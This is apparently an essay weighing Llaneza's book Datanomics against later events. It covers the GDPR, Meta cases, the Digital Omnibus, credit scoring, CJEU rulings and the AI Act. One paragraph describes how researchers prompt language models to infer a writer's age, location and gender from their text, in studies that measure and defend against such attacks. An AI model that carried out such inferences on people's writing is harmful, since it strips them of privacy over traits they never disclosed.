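The Commission's 2025 decision rested on the Digital Markets Act, which requires a gatekeeper to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse consent. The Commission found that Meta offered only full tracking or a fee between March and November 2024. The decision doesn't settle whether smaller companies may use a pay-or-consent model, because the Act doesn't apply to them.

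Spanish publishers sought money from Meta over its breach. Their association, AMI, argued that Meta had competed unfairly for advertising by "systematically" breaking data protection law between May 2018 and July 2023, as AFP's *Spanish court to start hearing media case against Meta* (2025) reported. During that period, Meta relied on a contract and then on legitimate interests. The claim used a Spanish law that, according to The Spanish Eye, treats it as unfair to profit in the market by breaking other laws.

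In November 2025 a commercial court in Madrid largely agreed and ordered Meta to pay 479 million euros plus 60 million in interest, according to Spain in English's *Court orders Meta to pay Spanish media companies nearly half a billion* (2025). The publishers had asked for 551 million. Del Castillo (2025), in *Meta, la prensa y el dopaje de datos*, considers the ruling important because it treats newspapers and platforms as direct competitors in a single advertising market. Meta said it would appeal.

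The ruling supports Llaneza's view that companies profit from data they have no right to use. It did little for the people whose data was used, since the money was for the publishers. Since early 2024, many Spanish newspapers have also asked their own readers to accept tracking or pay.

### Duties that no click can waive

A defender of the GDPR can argue that Llaneza gives consent too much weight. Consent is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and a hospital or an employer usually relies on another. Whatever the basis, a company must limit what it collects, keep it secure, delete it once it has served its purpose and show people their data on request. People cannot waive these duties by clicking "accept", so on this view it hardly matters that they skip the privacy policy.

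The comparison works only if regulators stop unlawful data use the way inspectors ground unsafe planes. Meta kept earning money from personalised advertising throughout the Irish case, and the dispute over the industry's framework also took years. Consent is only one of six legal bases for using personal data, but it matters more in online advertising than that suggests. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires it for nearly all advertising cookies, and the CJEU has rejected Meta's two main ways of avoiding it. The defender is right about hospitals and employers, but Llaneza has the stronger argument about the free apps and platforms that her publisher puts at the front of the book. Even there, the law has had some effect, and in 2020 Llaneza herself credited the GDPR with making privacy policies shorter and simpler.

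### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes its purpose as cutting businesses' compliance costs. Its changes to data protection were still not law in December 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own until February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The two must then negotiate a final text. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement in early October.

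The Commission wanted browsers to send a user's choice about tracking to each website automatically. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, considered this the only proposal in the package meant to help users as well as companies, and reported heavy lobbying against it. The member states have dropped the requirement for browsers. They still want fewer banners, but according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, they want only a limited reduction. If their version prevails, Europe will not adopt the change that Farronato, Fradkin and Lin found most useful, and people will still have to make the choice separately on each site.

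The member states were more protective than the Commission on another point, the definition of personal data. The Commission had proposed that a coded record should count as personal data only if the company holding it can realistically identify the person. That could have put some advertising identifiers outside the GDPR when certain companies held them. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states would keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.

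They also support letting companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests. Companies often do so already, but KIberblick notes that the practice is legally disputed. The new rule would confirm that companies don't need to ask for consent.

### Age checks and Meta's settlement over teenagers

In 2026, Llaneza commented on age checks after Bluesky asked her to prove her age with a credit card, a face scan or a scan of her identity card. She objected that a company that can recognise a face again still holds the important data, even if it deletes the photograph. She noted that the AEPD already considers copying identity cards excessive. She also asked how she could know that a larger company would not buy Bluesky and keep the data. This is again the problem of later uses, and because all three methods are intrusive, users have no real alternative.

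Llaneza accepts age checks in principle and favours the EU's digital identity wallet, an app that could confirm that someone is over 16 without giving their name. It would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. Llaneza says she is one of the people who have long worked on the wallet.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *With Meta's deal, the ones who stand to gain are the lawyers*, Llaneza writes that families will be blamed if teenagers remain hooked after Meta's settlement with US states. The settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and only a parent can lift the limit. AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay 17 billion dollars and add protections for teenagers to end claims by 47 states. Llaneza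 puts the guaranteed sum at 12.1 to 12.7 billion, with the rest payable only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms.

Llaneza has good evidence that optional protection fails. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified at the trial that most users never turn on safety features that are off by default. Only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" tool, which Instagram's head had presented as a success. An unread privacy policy fails in much the same way, because the company can point to a choice that hardly anyone makes.

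But the two-hour limit stays on unless a parent acts, so a family that does nothing keeps the protection, whereas someone who ignores a badly designed cookie banner may lose theirs. Meta also accepted duties that parents cannot waive, such as answering 90 per cent of reports of harmful content within six hours. Llaneza's stronger complaint is that the daily limit and the annual audit are guaranteed for only five years, while most of the other duties last ten.

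## Profiling and inferred data

Consent gives people the least control over inferred data, because that data does not yet exist when they click "accept". For example, a supermarket might use the address a customer gave and the purchases it recorded to infer that she is probably pregnant, and she may never learn that it made this inference.

People have weaker legal rights over what a company infers about them than over the data they provide. The GDPR lets them take the data they gave one service to a competitor, and European regulators extend this right to data the service observed, such as a search history, but not to what it inferred. People can still ask to see inferences about themselves and have errors corrected, but it is hard to prove that a prediction about a future event is wrong.

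Planeta's press sheet mentions a refused loan. According to Fouce, Datanomics also warns about predictive policing, biased models, secret algorithms and filter bubbles, in which software shows people mostly what they already agree with.

### From past customers to a new applicant

A lender that wants to predict who will repay starts with past customers, because it knows whether they repaid. It gives a computer their data, perhaps income, age, phone model and the hour at which they applied, and marks who defaulted. The computer searches for the combination of details that best separates defaulters from the rest, and the resulting formula is the trained model. When a new person applies, the model converts their details into a score, with their own payment record as only one of the inputs. The lender refuses anyone whose score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off.

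Tobias Berg and three colleagues studied more than 250,000 purchases at a German online shop that let customers pay after delivery. They found in 2020 that a few facts any website can see, such as the phone's operating system and the email provider, predicted who would fail to pay slightly better than a credit bureau's score did. So a person with a clean record could get a bad score because other people with the same kind of phone did not pay. That makes Planeta's example realistic, though it doesn't show how common such refusals are.

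Suppose a lender scores one million applicants, and 2 per cent of them would default. Its model correctly flags 90 per cent of the defaulters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27 per cent of the 67,000 flagged people would default. That is still more than thirteen times the rate among all applicants, so the model is informative. But reliable payers are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct flags. The lender could truthfully advertise that its model classifies 94.9 per cent of people correctly, although a model that flagged nobody would classify about 98 per cent correctly.

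Suppose a default costs the lender 3,000 euros and a repaid loan earns it 300. Refusing all 67,000 avoids 54 million euros in losses and gives up 14.7 million in profit, a net gain of 39.3 million. With this model, refusing them saves the lender money whenever a default costs more than about 2.7 times what a good loan earns. The 49,000 reliable people go without a loan, and the lender never learns that they would have repaid. The harm depends heavily on what the company does with the score. If an advertiser made the same errors, 49,000 people would see an irrelevant advertisement.

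### What a model can guess

The best-known demonstration of such guessing came in 2013, six years before *Datanomics*. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel collected the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 American volunteers, along with their profiles and questionnaire answers. They trained simple statistical models to predict the answers from the likes. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model could tell which was which 88 per cent of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican, the figure was 85 per cent. Few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model relied mostly on indirect clues.

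Those percentages describe choices between two people. Finding the members of a small minority in a whole population is much harder, for the same reason that the lender's model produced so many false alarms.

Language models have made this kind of guessing much easier because it no longer requires thousands of known cases. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes how someone places a person's writing between two pieces of instruction and asks the model for a list of traits, such as age, location and gender. Researchers measure success by counting the correct guesses. The prompts in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) also include instructions to explain each guess, rate its certainty, and use style and context as well as explicit facts.

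The standard test comes from Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who in 2024 gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, guessed traits such as income, occupation and place of residence correctly about 85 per cent of the time. The figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted only traits that human readers could establish with reasonable confidence. In 2026 Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used language models to link pseudonymous accounts to their owners' other profiles. In the best case, they found 68 per cent of the matches with nine out of ten identifications correct, while older methods found almost none.

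People are poor at defending themselves against such inference. For *Beyond PII* (2025), researchers asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short texts and then to rewrite the texts to prevent it. They judged only slightly better than chance, and their rewrites prevented the inference in 28 per cent of cases. Removing names and places doesn't solve the problem either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Staab's team got limited benefit from anonymising text, and that more capable models also infer more from photographs. This research is the strongest later support for Llaneza's argument about inference, and it rests on technology that barely existed when she wrote.

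Bollero (2026), in *La IA pone patas arriba la privacidad*, cites a forecast that AI inferences will directly cause most privacy incidents. The forecast comes from Gartner, a firm that sells advice. The experiments show what a model can infer from a text, but not how many companies do this.

### Biased data and police prediction

Fouce's point that processing is not neutral is well supported. A model can discriminate even when nobody involved is prejudiced. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a model that an American programme used to select patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally sick, the model underestimated how sick Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 18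 to 47 per cent.

Police data has a similar flaw because it records where officers made arrests, which only partly matches where people committed crimes. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, California. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs about equally. More patrols would produce more arrests on the same streets, and the algorithm would use those arrests to make its next predictions. This was a simulation, so it shows how the error can grow, not how a particular police force behaved.

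Checking a model for this kind of bias often requires the data that privacy law protects most strictly. A bank can't tell whether its model treats ethnic groups differently unless it knows or estimates its customers' ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, therefore lets more companies and public bodies process sensitive data to find and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Readers persuaded by Llaneza may dislike this, but without such data the bias would often go unmeasured.

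### Cambridge Analytica and political persuasion

The evidence for the book's political warnings, at least as Fouce reports them, is much weaker. Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic whose personality quiz about 300,000 people installed. Facebook estimated that the app reached up to 87 million people, counting those users' friends. The data included names, birthdays, locations and likes. Kogan used it to estimate personality traits, and Cambridge Analytica combined the results with large files it had bought from data brokers.

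The UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told Parliament in October 2020 that her investigation of Cambridge Analytica was over. She found that the company had mostly used familiar methods and off-the-shelf tools, and that some of its own staff worried that its leaders were exaggerating its influence. It had played no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from the party UKIP. None of this excuses how it got the data, and Denham's office had already fined Facebook 500,000 pounds, then the legal maximum, for failing to protect its users. But the investigation does not support Fouce's certainty that the scandal proved a threat to democracy.

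Experiments on targeted persuasion suggest modest effects. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues showed Facebook users beauty advertisements written for extroverts or introverts. Women who saw the version that matched their personality were about 50 per cent more likely to buy. But the campaign reached 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases, and critics pointed out that Facebook's own software had influenced who saw which version. Persuading voters is probably harder than selling cosmetics. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections.

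Conversational AI is more persuasive, but so far personal data seems to add little to its persuasiveness. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training and instructing the models to persuade made a large difference, while tailoring the arguments to the individual made a small one. The most persuasive models made many factual claims and were also less accurate. Manipulation by a persuasive chatbot that has no data about its user is therefore at least as worrying as manipulation that relies on profiling.

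### Filter bubbles

Fouce writes in the review that secret algorithms create filter bubbles, make people feel that everyone agrees, and lead to unexpected political decisions. During the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, working with Meta, tested part of this on more than 23,000 Facebook users. For three months, they cut the content these users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, but the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. About half of what the typical Facebook user saw came from like-minded sources, which is a large share but far from a complete filter bubble.

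Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, and the result doesn't show that ranking is harmless. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days. People who saw fewer posts hostile to the other party and to democratic norms felt about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. So algorithms can affect how people feel about their opponents, and hostile content may matter more than one-sided content, but these findings fall far short of explaining Brexit or Trump's election.

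### What the CJEU has said about inferences

The courts have been more receptive to Llaneza's concerns. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required public officials to publish declarations of interest, including a partner's name. As De Bandt's *The Court of Justice of the EU interprets the notion* explains, the name indirectly revealed the official's sexual orientation. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal" such facts gets the same protection as data that states them directly. A company that estimates sexual orientation from likes would therefore normally need explicit consent. It is hard to know how far this protection should extend, since a shopping list can reveal an illness and an address can suggest a religion.

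In December 2023 the CJEU ruled on the credit scores that SCHUFA, a private company, supplies to German banks. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. It was unclear whether a score counted as one, because the bank grants or refuses the loan. But the German court had found that banks relied on the scores so strongly that a bad one nearly always led to refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU concluded that in such cases the score was itself the decision. Otherwise the bank could have attributed a refusal to the score, while SCHUFA denied having made any decision.

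The CJEU's own summary of the ruling, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes scoring as permitted under certain conditions and leaves the German court to decide whether a national exception applied. Llaneza therefore overstated the ruling when she said, two days after it in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023), that it declared the German scoring system unlawful. The CJEU also ruled, more firmly, that German credit agencies, which had kept records of people's discharge from old debts for three years, must delete them after six months, as the public register did.

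An Austrian case comes closest to Planeta's example. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet had to explain to her, in terms she could understand, which data it had used and how. It could do this by telling her what change in her data would have produced a different result, but handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough.

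The ruling also limits the secrecy that Llaneza and Fouce complain about. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025, when it granted Civio, a transparency group, access to the source code of BOSCO, a public system that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Neither right helps someone who doesn't know that a score exists. Specialists can use source code to look for systematic errors, but a refused customer mostly needs to know what went wrong in her own case.

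### The AI Act and the AEPD's warning

The AI Act regulates systems according to how much harm they can do. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and predicting from profiling or personality traits alone whether an individual will commit a crime. Police may still predict where crime will happen. Credit scoring and CV sorting are legal but "high-risk", which brings duties such as checking the training data, keeping records and providing human oversight.

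The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The original eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| The ban on AI systems for making sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring and CV sorting | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

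The AI Act's duties for credit scoring and CV sorting were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU only gained time. Her main complaint is that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, so she is unlikely to agree with Llaneza about the solution.

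Until then, regulators must rely mostly on the GDPR. In September 2026 the AEPD warned a company planning to use AI to score CVs and rank candidates for jobs and internal moves. According to the AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), the company had told its staff about the tool but had not yet switched it on. The agency told it to assess the risks beforehand and to explain clearly to candidates what part the tool would play. The AEPD has good reason to intervene this early, having lost the LaLiga case because it punished before it explained. An early warning also helps candidates more than a fine, since most people never find out why an employer rejected them.

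### Llaneza on AI

Llaneza expected the AI Act to limit automated decisions based on personal data, including profiles of behaviour and emotion, but she doubted that fines would deter large foreign companies, which in her view treat possible penalties as a business cost. She also complained that the law did not address the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. That criticism was too harsh, since the final Act contains a chapter on these models, which has applied since August 2025.

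Llaneza was right that no regulation works without technical standards and that the main dispute would be over their details. The Commission asked CEN and its sister body CENELEC for standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the EU gave the delay as one reason for postponing the rules. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026. Llaneza has edited standards at CEN, and that experience clearly improved her judgement here.

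Llaneza has also commented on synthetic pornography, in which someone uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image. Like a prediction, the fabricated image is data about a person that the person never supplied. In her summary at Science Media Centre España, she states that no criminal offence covers it and that investigators lack the staff and equipment to examine phones quickly. She proposed restricting such tools to known developers and professional settings.

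Spanish judges have applied existing offences in at least one case. In June 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz held fifteen minors from Almendralejo responsible for twenty offences of degrading treatment over fake images of this kind. Spain then proposed an EU-wide ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes, according to the Gobierno de España's *La Unión Europea acuerda la propuesta de España de prohibir los 'deepfakes'* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December.

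The ban is narrower than Llaneza's proposal and does not limit who may develop image generators. It prohibits companies from offering a system that is designed to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. It also prohibits anyone from using a system to make them. It does not address the shortage of investigators.
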